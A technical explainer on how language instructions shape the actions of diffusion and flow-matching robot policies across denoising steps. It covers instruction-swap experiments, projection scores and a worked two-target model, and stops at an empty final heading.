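# At which denoising steps a language instruction shapes a robot's actions

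## How a diffusion policy turns an instruction into motion

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that produces movements in much the way an image generator produces pictures. It starts with random numbers and, over several passes through a neural network, gradually turns them into a short stretch of motion. Camera images and a written instruction guide every pass. In image generators, the early passes tend to determine the layout of a picture and the late ones its detail. Robots may follow a similar pattern, with early passes determining which object the arm goes for and late passes refining how it gets there. An experimenter can test this by changing the instruction between passes.

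In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain their training data using the example of a robot arm and a table with a red cup and a green cup on it. They record demonstrations of grasping each cup from the same starting image, so the image alone cannot determine what the arm should do. "Pick up the red cup" and "pick up the green cup" form an instruction pair, which is two instructions for the same scene that require different behaviour.

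The controller in such a scene is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes in camera images, the robot's state (mainly its joint angles) and a written instruction, and outputs movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that many later policies share. The design starts with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web, and adds a second, much smaller set of weights, called the action expert, which turns noise into motion.

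The action expert generates a sequence of future commands, called an action chunk, all at once. In π0 a chunk holds 50 commands, which at 50 commands a second is one second of motion. Each command is a list of numbers for the joints and the gripper. *MambaAct* (Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues, 2026) pads every command to 32 numbers, so a chunk of 50 is a block of 1,600 numbers, and the network works on all of them together.

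### From noise to an action chunk

The usual method for producing the chunk is flow matching. Training begins with a recorded chunk a, say from a demonstration in which a person steered the gripper to the red cup, and a block ε of the same size, full of random Gaussian numbers. The training program mixes the two in a proportion t, the noise level:

x_t = (1 − t)·a + t·ε

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 0 it is the recorded motion. In between, x_t lies on the straight line from one to the other, and as t grows it moves along that line at the constant rate ε − a, the noise minus the action. This rate is the velocity that the network has to learn. Its inputs are the noisy chunk x_t, the noise level t, the observation o (images and robot state) and the instruction ℓ, and its output is an estimate v(x_t, t, o, ℓ). Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error small, on average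 over demonstrations, draws of noise and noise levels:

L = E ‖ v(x_t, t, o, ℓ) − (ε − a) ‖²

In training, Pham and colleagues draw the noise level t from a distribution that favours high noise, with about 65 per cent of draws falling in the noisier half of the range. Black and colleagues also favour high noise. They argue that a robot's observation narrows down the right action far more than a caption narrows down a picture, so even the average action is hard to predict. The network has to predict that average when its input is nearly all noise.

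At generation time there is no recorded chunk. The program draws a fresh block of noise, calls it x_1, and then calls the network ten times. After each call it moves the chunk a little way against the velocity:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ·v(x_t, t, o, ℓ), with Δ = 1/10

This is Euler's method, the simplest way of following a rate of change, and each call of the network is one denoising step. For example, suppose one number in the chunk, the sideways position of the gripper in the last command, should be 0.2 but starts as noise at 1.4. The velocity is 1.2, so each step subtracts 0.12, and the number reaches 0.2 after ten steps.

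If the predicted velocity were perfect, one full-length step would work just as well. Real policies need several because the network isn't given a. Many combinations of recorded chunk and noise could have produced the same x_t, and training on squared error pushes the network's output towards the average of their velocities. That average changes as the noise decreases, so the program has to recompute it at each step. Policies usually take ten steps, but *GR00T N1* (2025), which presents a humanoid robot policy from NVIDIA, reports that four were enough.

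In classic diffusion, which predates flow matching, the network estimates the noise in the chunk rather than a velocity, and a fixed schedule of coefficients determines how much of that noise each step removes. *Dita* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2025), for instance, trains a robot policy of this kind on 1,000 noise levels and generates actions in 20 steps.

### Where the instruction enters

The formulas leave open how ℓ gets into v, and designers have chosen several routes.

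In π0 and its successor, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in *π0.5* (2025), the instruction influences the actions through shared attention. Attention lets each token, or element of a transformer network's input, draw on other tokens. A token here is a piece of a word, a patch of an image or one command of the noisy chunk. The command tokens can draw on the image and word tokens, but not the reverse. Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026) explain in *Shallow-π* that because the noisy chunk never affects the vision-language features, these stay the same at every denoising step, so the program can compute them once, store them and reuse them. Reusing them saves considerable time, since Black and colleagues measured 46 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card for processing the observation once and 27 milliseconds for all ten calls of the action expert.

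The stored features for "red cup" are complete before step 0 and do not change afterwards. So if the instruction affects the actions more at one denoising step than at another, the difference must come from how the action expert uses those features as the chunk and the noise level change.

Image and word tokens can attend to each other before the action expert reads either, so the stored features of the image patches that show the red cup may already contain information about the instruction. Blocking the action expert's access to the word tokens alone therefore may not remove the instruction's influence.

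π0.5 as Physical Intelligence describes it also has a stage before denoising. Given a broad request such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then works from the subtask and not from the original request. With requests of that kind, some of the choosing between objects is over before any noise appears. Pham and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement for their version of the model, in which the instruction itself goes into the vision-language part.

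NVIDIA's GR00T N1 keeps language and action further apart. Its action module is a separate transformer that alternates self-attention and cross-attention layers. The self-attention layers combine information from the noisy commands and the robot's state, and the cross-attention layers add information from the vision-language model's output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) examines a later version, N1.7, which has 32 layers and by default gives access to the word tokens only at every fourth layer. Every denoising step runs through all 32 layers, so language enters at several points in each step.

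The route by which an instruction enters the network does seem to affect where it acts. When Wulff and Cangelosi altered instructions and traced the effect through the layers, they found it concentrated in the early cross-attention layers of GR00T N1.7, while in π0.5 it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. They treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis, since the two models differ in other ways too. Their comparison is also across layers, so it does not show at which denoising steps language acts.

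Hou and colleagues put the words, the image features and the noisy commands into one sequence, which a single transformer processes without a separate action expert.

World action models are trained to generate future video as well as actions, and the instruction can reach the actions less directly in these models. The ones that Ji and colleagues study are derived from a video generator, and the instruction enters the visual features through cross-attention. In one of them, Motus, the action part has no cross-attention to language, so the instruction can affect the actions only through the video part. The network rebuilds the features that carry the instruction at each denoising step from video that is still partly noise, so they are not fixed.

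Some world action models can act without generating future video. *Language-Forcing* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that can do this because its action tokens draw on the robot's state and the current image but never on the future video. FastWAM, one of the policies tested in *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also learns from video in training but does not predict it when it runs. A finding about when language shapes Motus's actions may therefore not hold even for closely related models.

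### Why all influence passes through the velocities

The routes have one thing in common. The program draws the starting noise without regard to the instruction, so x_1 contains no information about which cup the user wants. Everything the instruction does to the chunk, it does through v. Write v_0 for the velocity at step 0, v_1 for the next, and so on, and add up the ten Euler steps:

finished chunk = ε − (1/10)·(v_0 + v_1 + … + v_9)

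Now run the policy twice on the cup scene with the same noise, once for each instruction, and subtract. The noise cancels:

chunk(red) − chunk(green) = −(1/10)·Σ [v_k(red) − v_k(green)], summed over k = 0 to 9

The difference between reaching for the red cup and reaching for the green one is therefore the sum of ten velocity differences. If these are all close to zero, or cancel out, the arm makes the same movement under both instructions. Jiang and colleagues observed policies that keep going to a familiar object after the wording changes, and such policies are not rare.

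Comparing the sizes of the ten terms is not enough to tell which step matters most, because the terms are not independent. At step 0 both runs start from the same noise, so v_0(red) and v_0(green) can differ only because of the words. By step 4 the two noisy chunks have usually drifted apart, so the velocities differ partly because of the words and partly because of the chunks. A large term late in the sum could be a new effect of language, or it could be the continuation of a movement already set at an earlier step.

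### Denoising steps and control steps

The word "step" has two meanings for a robot policy. The policy computes each chunk in a series of denoising steps, and the robot then takes one control step for every command it carries out. Black and colleagues' 50-hertz robots execute 25 of the 50 commands in a chunk, which takes half a second, and the policy then computes a new chunk from a new camera image. One minute of operation therefore involves 3,000 control steps, 120 chunks and 1,200 denoising steps. Other teams compute new chunks at different intervals. Pham and colleagues do so after five control steps on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and after 30 on their real arm.

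All ten denoising steps for a chunk use the same camera image, and each step revises all the commands at once. Step 0 and step 9 therefore both alter the whole movement, from the start of the reach to the grasp, but at different noise levels.

The two kinds of step are easy to confuse because existing research on "step-wise language sensitivity" concerns control steps rather than denoising steps. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages and found that the average success rate fell by 32 to 46 percentage points, depending on the language and the policy. At each control step, they measured how strongly the action responds to small changes in the word tokens, relative to small changes in the image tokens. This ratio varied greatly during a task. Of 100 failed attempts they inspected, 53 first went irrecoverably wrong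 while the arm was moving to its target, and 18 at the grasp.

That is good evidence that the instruction matters most when the arm has to move toward one thing rather than another, but it doesn't show which denoising steps depend on the instruction. A policy could use the instruction only during the first second of a task and, within each chunk of that second, use it at step 0, at step 9 or evenly across all steps.

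### Notation

This report follows the convention of Pham and colleagues, in which t = 1 is pure noise, t = 0 is the finished chunk, and the velocity is noise minus action. Like Ji and colleagues, it calls the first network call step 0. With ten steps, step k takes place at t = 1 − k/10, so the last call, step 9, receives a chunk at t = 0.1. "Early" always refers to the steps with high noise.

Much of the literature counts the other way, and authors disagree on the sign of the velocity as well.

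| Source | Pure noise | Finished chunk | What the network learns to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 1 | 0 | noise minus action |
| Black and colleagues | 0 | 1 | noise minus action |
| *π0.5* | 0 | 1 | noise minus action |
| *GR00T N1* | 0 | 1 | noise minus action |
| Jeon and colleagues | 0 | 1 | action minus noise |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | 0 | 1 | action minus noise |
| Hou and colleagues | 1,000 | 0 | the noise itself |

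Black and colleagues' printed formulas are inconsistent by one sign. Their noise level increases from noise to action and their update adds the velocity, so the target should be action minus noise, but they print noise minus action. Coded literally, the formulas would push the chunk away from the data. *GR00T N1* has the same mismatch, and reversing one sign fixes it in both cases. For sources that put noise at 0 and the finished chunk at 1, the conversion is to subtract their noise level from 1 and to reverse the velocity wherever it means action minus noise. In Dong and colleagues' formulas, t is the number of the control step, not a noise level.

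## What it means for an instruction to have influence at one noise level

After step 0, the velocities of the red-cup run and the green-cup run differ partly because the instructions differ and partly because the action chunks now differ too. Measures of influence treat these two causes differently, so the same policy can look sensitive to language at late steps on one measure but not on another.

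The run for the green cup is the receiver, and the run for the red cup is the donor, which supplies the new instruction. Their instructions are ℓ_R and ℓ_D, and their finished chunks are x_R and x_D. Their noisy chunks entering step k are x_k^R and x_k^D, both at noise level t_k = 1 − k/10. The image and the robot's state never change, so the formulas leave them out.

### Comparing velocities

Local sensitivity is the simplest measure. Take the receiver's noisy chunk at step k, call the network on it once with each instruction, and subtract:

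s_k = v(x_k^R, t_k, ℓ_D) − v(x_k^R, t_k, ℓ_R)

The length of s_k shows whether the instruction changes the network's output at this noise level for this chunk. The length can vary with the chunk, so using the donor's chunk might give a different value. s_k also doesn't show whether later steps keep or undo the change.

The gap between two complete runs lets each run follow its own chunk:

g_k = v(x_k^D, t_k, ℓ_D) − v(x_k^R, t_k, ℓ_R)

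It measures how far apart the two runs' velocities are at this step, from whatever cause. Adding and subtracting v(x_k^R, t_k, ℓ_D) separates the causes:

g_k = s_k + [v(x_k^D, t_k, ℓ_D) − v(x_k^R, t_k, ℓ_D)]

Only the chunk changes within the bracket while the words stay fixed, so the bracket contains the influence carried over from earlier steps. The bracket is zero at step 0 because both runs start from the same noise.

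Carried influence can reach a network call that receives no words. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which calls the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the outputs. The prompt can still change the output of the unprompted call, because the previous update has already altered the noisy image that both calls share. A theorem in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) shows that this change is at most the prompt's contribution to that update multiplied by the unprompted output's sensitivity to its input.

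Jiang and colleagues use a measure of the gap kind. They take the network's internal state after each layer, pass it through the policy's own output layer to get a provisional velocity v̂, and move the chunk one step with it. Then they compute the mean squared difference between the two results, over the n numbers in the chunk:

D_k = (1/n)·‖(x_k^D − Δ·v̂_k^D) − (x_k^R − Δ·v̂_k^R)‖²

The robot never executes the altered actions. All observations come from one successful rollout per model, so both runs receive the same images, and they also start from the same noise. But D_k is computed from the noisy chunks themselves, so it includes any separation built up in earlier steps. D_k generally grew towards the late steps in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but that alone doesn't show that the instruction has more influence at those steps. D_k also measures distance without direction, so, as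 they warn, it does not measure movement toward the newly named object.

### Swapping the instruction during a run

Velocity measures capture an instruction's effect only at the step where they are taken. An instruction swap shows how that effect changes the finished chunk. x[S] is the chunk produced when the network receives the donor's instruction at the steps in the set S and the receiver's instruction at all other steps. If S is empty, the result is x_R, and if S contains all ten steps, it is x_D. The table shows three useful choices of S, each with the swap or split at step 3.

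| Test | Chunk | Instruction at steps 0 to 9 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step swap | x[{k}] | R R R D R R R R R R | Is the donor's instruction at this step alone enough to change the movement? |
| Early swap (before the split) | x[{0, …, i−1}] | D D D R R R R R R R | Is early language enough, even when the later words contradict it? |
| Late swap (from the split on) | x[{i, …, 9}] | R R R D D D D D D D | Can late language still change the outcome? |

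These tests are modeled on research on image generators. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) use a late swap, starting with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switching at a chosen step to one that asks for an old person. They also tried the reverse switch, to see when the generator could still drop the concept, but found it less stable and did not use it as a main measure. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), varied the step in a 50-step generation from which one prompt's end-of-text token replaced another's. In a separate test, it supplied the prompt for only part of the generation.

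Experimenters can also remove language from a window of steps instead of replacing it. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this in a four-step image generator by suppressing the internal features for a word such as "cat", either at steps 0 and 1 or at steps 2 and 3. Removal tests whether language in that window is necessary, while a one-step swap tests whether language at that step is sufficient. Language at a given step can easily be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse.

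The early swap and the late swap are more closely related than they appear in the table. A run with "red" before step 3 and "green" from then on is an early swap if red is the donor and a late swap if green is. The two tests would therefore give the same information if the policy treated the two instructions symmetrically. They give different information when the scene favours one cup. Suppose the policy strongly tends to take the green cup and follows "red" only if it receives that word at every step. With red as the donor, both swaps then end at the green cup, because "red" is not enough to change the outcome in either the early or the late steps alone. An experimenter who ran only the late swap might wrongly conclude that the early steps had determined which cup the robot took.

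In another test, the experimenter replaces the receiver's noisy chunk at step i with the donor's, x_i^D, and lets the receiver finish with its own instruction. This shows whether the partly denoised chunk carries the effect of the donor's instruction forward. In a VLA with stored language features and a sampler that adds no fresh noise, only the chunk passes from one step to the next, so the result is identical to that of an early swap with its split at i. In a world action model that denoises video alongside the actions, the noisy video passes between steps too. An experimenter can replace the chunk, the video or both to find out which carries the effect, and Ji and colleagues replaced both.

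### Why single-step effects need not add up

It would be convenient if each step had a share of the influence and the ten shares came to 100 per cent. There is one case where this works. Suppose the network were so simple that the chunk and the words contributed separately:

v(x, t_k, ℓ) = M_k·x + c_k(ℓ)

Here M_k is a fixed matrix and c_k(ℓ) depends only on the instruction and the step. Local sensitivity is then s_k = c_k(ℓ_D) − c_k(ℓ_R), and a one-step swap changes the finished chunk by

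x[{k}] − x_R = −Δ·(I − Δ·M_9)···(I − Δ·M_(k+1))·s_k

The product in the middle describes what the later steps do to a change made at step k. These steps may amplify or shrink it, so a step with a large s_k can have a small effect on the movement. The effects of all ten steps sum to exactly x_D − x_R.

Real networks process the instruction and the action chunk together, so the effects of individual steps may not add up to 100 per cent. For example, a policy might go to the red cup if it receives "red" at step 0, step 1, or both. Either step alone then produces the full effect, and the two effects add up to 200 per cent. If a policy needs "red" at both steps, each step alone produces 0 per cent. Asking what share belongs to step 0 means little in either case.

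The effect of an instruction at one step also depends on how much of the noise range that step covers. The policy in *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses four steps. If they are equal, step 0 covers noise levels from 1 down to 0.75, while in a policy with ten equal steps it covers only 1 down to 0.9. As steps get shorter, the effect of any one of them shrinks towards zero. One-step results from two policies are therefore comparable only if the steps cover the same noise interval.

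Attribution patching makes deliberate use of a linear approximation. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how some outcome M would change if an internal state a_R in the receiver's run became the donor's state a_D. Activation patching makes the replacement and runs the network again. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient of M, which gives the rate at which M responds to small changes in the state:

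activation patching: M(a_D) − M(a_R)

attribution patching: (a_D − a_R)ᵀ·∇M(a_R)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every layer and token from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a new pass for each. Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to robot policies. Their outcome M was the flow-matching error against the original demonstration, so they measured damage to the expected movement, not movement towards a new target. The results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is no better than chance. For directional words such as "left", attribution patching estimated almost no effect at some π0.5 layers where activation patching had a strong effect. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be the cause.

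They report effects by layer, but the method extends to denoising steps if one treats the language features at each step as a separate input and takes the gradient of the finished chunk's score with respect to each. However, a gradient can miss threshold effects, such as a choice between two cups. Gradients save a lot of work when there are thousands of layer and token positions to test. With ten steps, the real swaps take little compute, so there is little reason to estimate their effects.

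### The projection score

A swap produces a chunk x, and the experimenter has to decide whether it resembles x_R or x_D. Ji and colleagues use a projection score:

λ(x) = ⟨x − x_R, x_D − x_R⟩ / ‖x_D − x_R‖²

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is 0 for the receiver's chunk and 1 for the donor's. Other chunks can score below 0 or above 1.

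Take a chunk of only two numbers, which give the gripper's final position in centimetres to the right and forward. The receiver ends at the green cup, x_R = (0, 10), and the donor at the red cup, x_D = (20, 20). The difference between them is (20, 10), with squared length 400 + 100 = 500. If a swapped run ends at (16, 18), it has moved (16, 8) from the green cup, and

λ = (16·20 + 8·10) / 500 = 400/500 = 0.8

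Now let another run end at (12, 26). It has moved (12, 16), and λ = (12·20 + 16·10)/500, which is 0.8 again. But this gripper is 10 centimetres from the red cup and the other only 4.5. The score measures progress along the straight line from one chunk to the other and ignores any sideways difference, meaning one at right angles to that line. Ji and colleagues point out this limitation. A second number can cover it, namely the sideways distance as a fraction of the distance between the two original chunks:

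r(x) = ‖x − x_R − λ(x)·(x_D − x_R)‖ / ‖x_D − x_R‖

For the run that ends at (16, 18) this is 0, and for the one at (12, 26) it is 0.4.

The score is meaningless when both instructions give nearly the same chunk, because there is almost no difference in behaviour to transfer. If the policy goes to the green cup whatever the user asks, the donor might end at (0.2, 10.1). The squared length in the denominator is then 0.05, and a swapped run that strays one centimetre to the right, to (1, 10), scores 0.2/0.05 = 4. An experimenter should therefore check ‖x_D − x_R‖ first and exclude pairs for which it is no larger than ordinary variation.

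The score also depends on units, because a chunk mixes joint angles with gripper openings and whichever has the largest numbers dominates. Jiang and colleagues compute their distances on normalised actions and leave out entries that the robot does not use. The same precautions make sense for λ.

Reversing the roles of donor and receiver turns a score of λ into 1 − λ. An early swap in one direction is a late swap in the other, so the early and late scores for the same split must add up to 1 when averaged over both directions. This holds for any network, so it is not evidence that the effects of different steps add up. The sum can differ from 1 in a single direction, or when the experimenter transfers something other than the instruction alone. Ji and colleagues transfer the outputs of the layers that read the text, which also depend on the partly denoised video, and in one of their comparisons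 the two complementary parts scored 0.95 and 0.13.

A coarser measure is a yes-or-no count of whether each swapped run switched to the donor's behaviour. Ji and colleagues group chunks by behaviour, such as which arm moves, and count the switches. Sammani and colleagues have a vision-language model answer whether the finished image shows the concept, and report the proportion of random seeds for which it does. An average λ of 0.5 can mean that half the runs go to the red cup and half to the green, or that every run ends between the cups and the gripper closes on nothing. The count distinguishes these two cases, but it misses partial shifts and needs more runs. With 20 seeds and a true rate of one half, its standard error is 11 percentage points. It makes sense to report both the count and the average λ.

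### The swap test for a ten-step policy

For a VLA with stored language features, the whole test goes as follows.

1. Choose a scene and an instruction pair. Run the vision-language part on the same image once with each instruction, and store both sets of features.
2. Draw one block of starting noise and use it for every run.
3. Run the policy with the receiver's features at all ten steps, and again with the donor's. Save the noisy chunk before each step.
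4. For each of the 11 split points, i = 0 to 10, use the donor's features before step i and the receiver's from step i on. Then reverse the roles.
5. Record λ, the sideways distance r and the behaviour for each finished chunk.
6. Repeat with many blocks of noise, and then with other scenes and instruction pairs.

In step 4, the swap has to replace all the stored features, including those of the image patches. Otherwise, part of the old instruction could remain.

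The split points 0 and 10 are controls. With a split at 0, no step uses the donor's features, so λ must be 0, and with a split at 10, every step uses them, so λ must be 1. Ji and colleagues obtained 0.000 and 1.000 in every case. These controls catch programming errors, such as a cache that was not replaced, but they don't help interpret the splits in between.

Many seeds are necessary because the starting noise may favour one cup. Sammani and colleagues redraw any starting noise that would lead to the concept under the neutral prompt. They also vary the wording of their prompts to make sure that the timing doesn't depend on one phrase. For a robot, the corresponding check is whether the two unswapped runs behave differently at all. Ji and colleagues screened 87 sets of instructions and kept the six that reliably changed the policy's behaviour. Such screening is reasonable, but the results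 then describe how language affects behaviour when it has an effect, not how often it has one.

Running every split from the first step takes 11 splits × 2 directions × 10 steps = 220 calls of the action expert for each block of noise. Half of these are unnecessary. The two unswapped runs take 20 calls and serve as the end points for both directions. A run split at step i can start from the saved chunk and needs only the remaining 10 − i calls, which add up to 45 in each direction for i = 1 to 9. The total is 20 + 90 = 110 calls, or N(N + 1) for a policy with N steps. Local sensitivity needs no extra calls, since the first call after each split is the one needed to compute s_k. One-step swaps in both directions add 72 calls.

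The 110 calls take a modest amount of compute, equal to denoising 11 ordinary chunks, and the vision-language part runs only twice however many blocks of noise the experimenter draws. *MambaAct* reports that ten-step denoising accounts for 70.1 per cent of the time π0.5 takes to produce a chunk, and that denoising time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. World action models that rebuild their language-dependent features at every step use more compute, because each call also runs the video part.

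### Unfamiliar combinations of chunk and instruction

The main objection to swap tests is that they put the network in situations that were rare in training. A training example pairs "pick up the red cup" with a noisy version of a movement to the red cup. After a late swap, the network receives those words together with a partly denoised movement to the green one. If the words don't affect its output, language may no longer matter at this noise level. But it may also be that the network was never trained on such a contradiction, in which case its output shows little about ordinary runs.

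The size of the mismatch depends on the noise level. Suppose one number in the chunk is −1 for the green cup and +1 for the red. At noise level t, the noisy values centre on −(1 − t) and +(1 − t), each with a spread of t, so the centres are 2(1 − t)/t spreads apart. At t = 0.9 that distance is 0.22, and a noisy green movement looks much like a noisy red one. At t = 0.5 it is 2. At t = 0.1 it is 18, and training practically never pairs a noisy green movement with the instruction for the red cup. The objection is therefore weak for a split at step 1 and very strong for a split at step 9. Local sensitivity has the same weakness at late steps, because it also pairs the receiver's chunk with the donor's words.

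The problem is general to this kind of experiment. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple geometric case how two normal states can combine into an abnormal one. If the normal states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on its edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point as far as 1.41r from the centre. The paper also tests three common ways of editing a network's internal states, and all three produced states further from the normal ones than normal states are from each other. Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. The paper calls it pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs never use, because the network may then behave as the experimenter expected but for the wrong reason.

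One control is to measure how unusual the swapped state is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), made for studying models that score the answers of language models, fits a normal distribution to ordinary internal states, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of an altered state a:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(a − μ))

It flags states with D above 2. For a swap test, one would fit the distribution to the noisy chunks that the donor's own runs reach at the same noise level, then compute D for the receiver's chunk. A threshold of 2 would be too low for a chunk of 70 numbers, because normal examples have a D of about √70, or 8.4. The threshold should instead come from the spread among unswapped runs.

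Another control compares disturbances of equal size. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions at two neighbouring token positions in language models. The interventions moved the internal states about equally far from normal but had markedly different effects on stated confidence, so the disturbance alone could not explain the result. The equivalent test for a robot swaps in a paraphrase of the receiver's own instruction that changes the stored features as much as the donor's instruction does. If only the donor's instruction redirects the arm, general disruption is an unlikely cause. Ji and colleagues similarly compared two swaps that altered the network's internal signal by 19.3 and 18.6 per cent, and only one redirected the movement.

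This comparison protects against a false positive. When a late swap has no effect, the result could be a false negative, and the sideways distance r is more useful for checking that. If λ and r are both close to 0, the network completed the receiver's movement cleanly despite the new words. If r is large, the contradiction damaged the movement, and a low λ should not count as evidence that language had stopped influencing it.

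Even a clean null result from a late instruction swap supports only a limited conclusion. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make. A late swap directly tests whether a new instruction can still redirect a half-finished chunk. It gives only indirect evidence about whether the late steps use the instruction in a normal run, where the instruction and chunk agree and the instruction might still help adjust the grasp. Withholding the instruction at late steps tests this second question more directly. Image generators with classifier-free guidance suit such a test well because they already make a call without the prompt at every step. Robot policies may not, because Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both react strongly to an empty instruction, which may be as unlike their training data as a contradictory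 one.

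## Why early steps can fix the choice, worked out for two targets

A version of the cup scene with only two possible chunks can be solved by hand, and it shows when to expect an early choice. Movements are measured from the midpoint between the two chunks, so the chunks are +μ for the red cup and −μ for the green one, where μ is a list of numbers as long as a chunk. Given the instruction, +μ is the right chunk with probability w, which might be 0.95 for "pick up the red cup" and 0.05 for "pick up the green cup". We also assume the network is exact, meaning it outputs precisely the average velocity that training aims at.

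The calculation is an illustration built from standard ingredients, not a published result. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (Klinger, Urfin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula for two clusters of unequal weight, of which the formula below is a special case.

### What the instruction and the chunk each contribute

Whichever target a is, +μ or −μ, the noisy chunk x scatters around (1 − t)·a with a spread of t in every number. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the instruction by the ratio of the two densities:

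odds of +μ = w/(1 − w) × exp(−‖x − (1 − t)μ‖²/2t²) / exp(−‖x + (1 − t)μ‖²/2t²)

When the squares are multiplied out, everything cancels except the products of x and μ. The logarithm of the odds is then

L = log(w/(1 − w)) + 2(1 − t)·⟨x, μ⟩/t²

The first term is the instruction, which is +2.94 for w = 0.95 and −2.94 for w = 0.05 at every step. The second term is the evidence already in the chunk. It is zero at t = 1, where the chunk is pure noise, and grows quickly as t falls. If m is the length of μ in noise units, where one unit is the standard deviation of one number in the starting noise, then the evidence for a chunk heading to +μ averages 2(1 − t)²m²/t². With m = 3, that is 0.2 at t = 0.9, 18 at t = 0.5 and 1,458 at t = 0.1. An instruction term of 2.94 is therefore much larger than the evidence at t = 0.9 but negligible compared with it at t = 0.1.

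The network's best guess at the finished chunk is the average of the two targets, weighted by their probabilities, which works out as â = μ·tanh(L/2). The velocity is (x − â)/t, and the Euler update becomes

x_new = â + (t_new/t)·(x − â)

Each step moves the chunk part of the way towards the current guess, and the last step, with t_new = 0, outputs the guess itself. This creates a feedback loop. If the instruction moves the first guess towards +μ, the chunk shifts slightly towards +μ, and that shift pushes the network's next guess towards +μ as well. An early instruction can therefore keep its effect after the instruction has changed.

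### When the last instruction wins

Now set w = 1 for "red" and w = 0 for "green", so that each instruction rules out the other cup completely. The guess â is then +μ or −μ whatever the chunk looks like, and the update is

x_new = a + (t_new/t)·(x − a)

with a set by the current instruction. At the final step x_new = a. The last instruction the network receives wins completely, even if it arrives only for that one call. In a swap test on such a policy, a late swap would score λ = 1 at every split up to the last step, and an early swap would score 0 unless it covered every step. Local sensitivity would grow too, because the two velocities differ by 2m/t. In a ten-step run the difference is ten times as large at step 9 as at step 0.

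So early steps fix the choice only if the policy leaves some probability on the other target. For example, with w = 0.95 and 0.05, m = 3 and t = 0.5, a chunk halfway along the receiver's path is at −0.5μ. Changing the instruction there changes the network's guess by less than a millionth of μ.

Very little leftover probability is enough. The average evidence equals the instruction's log-odds, ℓ = log(w/(1 − w)), at the noise level

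t = m/(m + √(ℓ/2))

For m = 3, this is 0.71 with w = 0.95 and 0.62 with w = 0.999. It is still 0.48 if the instruction leaves the other cup a one-in-a-billion chance, so in an exact network the chunk would begin to outweigh the words about halfway through. A trained network probably would not behave this way, since no set of demonstrations could teach it a probability that small.

The shape of a real policy's denoising paths gives a hint of how close it comes to w = 1, because the path is straight when there is only one possible target and bends where the choice happens when there are two. *SnapFlow* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the velocity field of a well-trained VLA as nearly straight and therefore tolerant of a single step. Its version of π0.5, retrained to make one call, succeeded in 98.75 per cent of LIBERO trials, against 97.75 per cent for the ten-call original. This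 result is consistent with a policy that has little left to decide once it has read the instruction, but it is weak evidence about w, because the retrained network could also have learned to pick a target from the starting noise in one call.

### One step with the donor's instruction

In one case between the extremes, a policy with 20 equal steps receives the donor's instruction (w = 0.95) at step 0 only and the receiver's (w = 0.05) at the other 19.

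At step 0 the chunk contains no evidence, so the guess is simply 0.95·μ − 0.05·μ = 0.9μ. The update takes t from 1 to 0.95 and gives

x = 0.9μ + 0.95·(ε − 0.9μ) = 0.045μ + 0.95ε

The chunk has moved 4.5 per cent of the way to the red cup and is otherwise still noise. At step 1 the network sees this chunk together with the opposite instruction, worth −2.94. The evidence in the chunk is

2 × 0.05 × ⟨x, μ⟩/0.95² ≈ 0.0050·m² + 0.105·m·z

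where z is a standard normal number that depends on the starting noise. The average grows with the square of m and the spread only with m, so the length of μ decides which instruction prevails. Following the remaining 19 updates through gives the proportion of runs that finish at the red cup.

| Length m | Average evidence after step 0 | Spread | Runs ending at +μ with the donor at step 0 only | Runs ending at +μ with the receiver throughout |
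|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 8% | 4% |
| 30 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 73% | 1% |
| 60 | 18 | 6.3 | 99% | under 0.1% |

With m = 3, the first step has little effect, and the receiver's 19 calls almost always determine the target. With m = 60, the first step nearly always determines it. With m = 30, the donor's single call usually determines the target, but the starting noise reverses the result in about a quarter of the runs.

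A shift of 4.5 per cent can outweigh an instruction because the network combines small shifts across many numbers. Suppose every number in the chunk differs by 0.2 noise units between the midpoint and either target. After step 0 each number has moved by 0.009, against noise of 0.95, which is too little to detect in any single number. A chunk with m = 30 has 22,500 such numbers, and their combined shift is about 1.4 times the noise. A chunk of 224 numbers with the same gap has m = 3, and its combined shift is only about a seventh of the noise.

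The last column of the table shows that coarse steps can make a policy appear to follow the instruction more reliably than its learned probabilities imply. An exact policy with w = 0.05 should go to the red cup in 5 per cent of runs. With m = 30 it does so in 1 per cent, and with m = 60 almost never, because the first step is so long that the choice is settled before the chunk's own noise can affect it.

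### Decision times in the theory of diffusion

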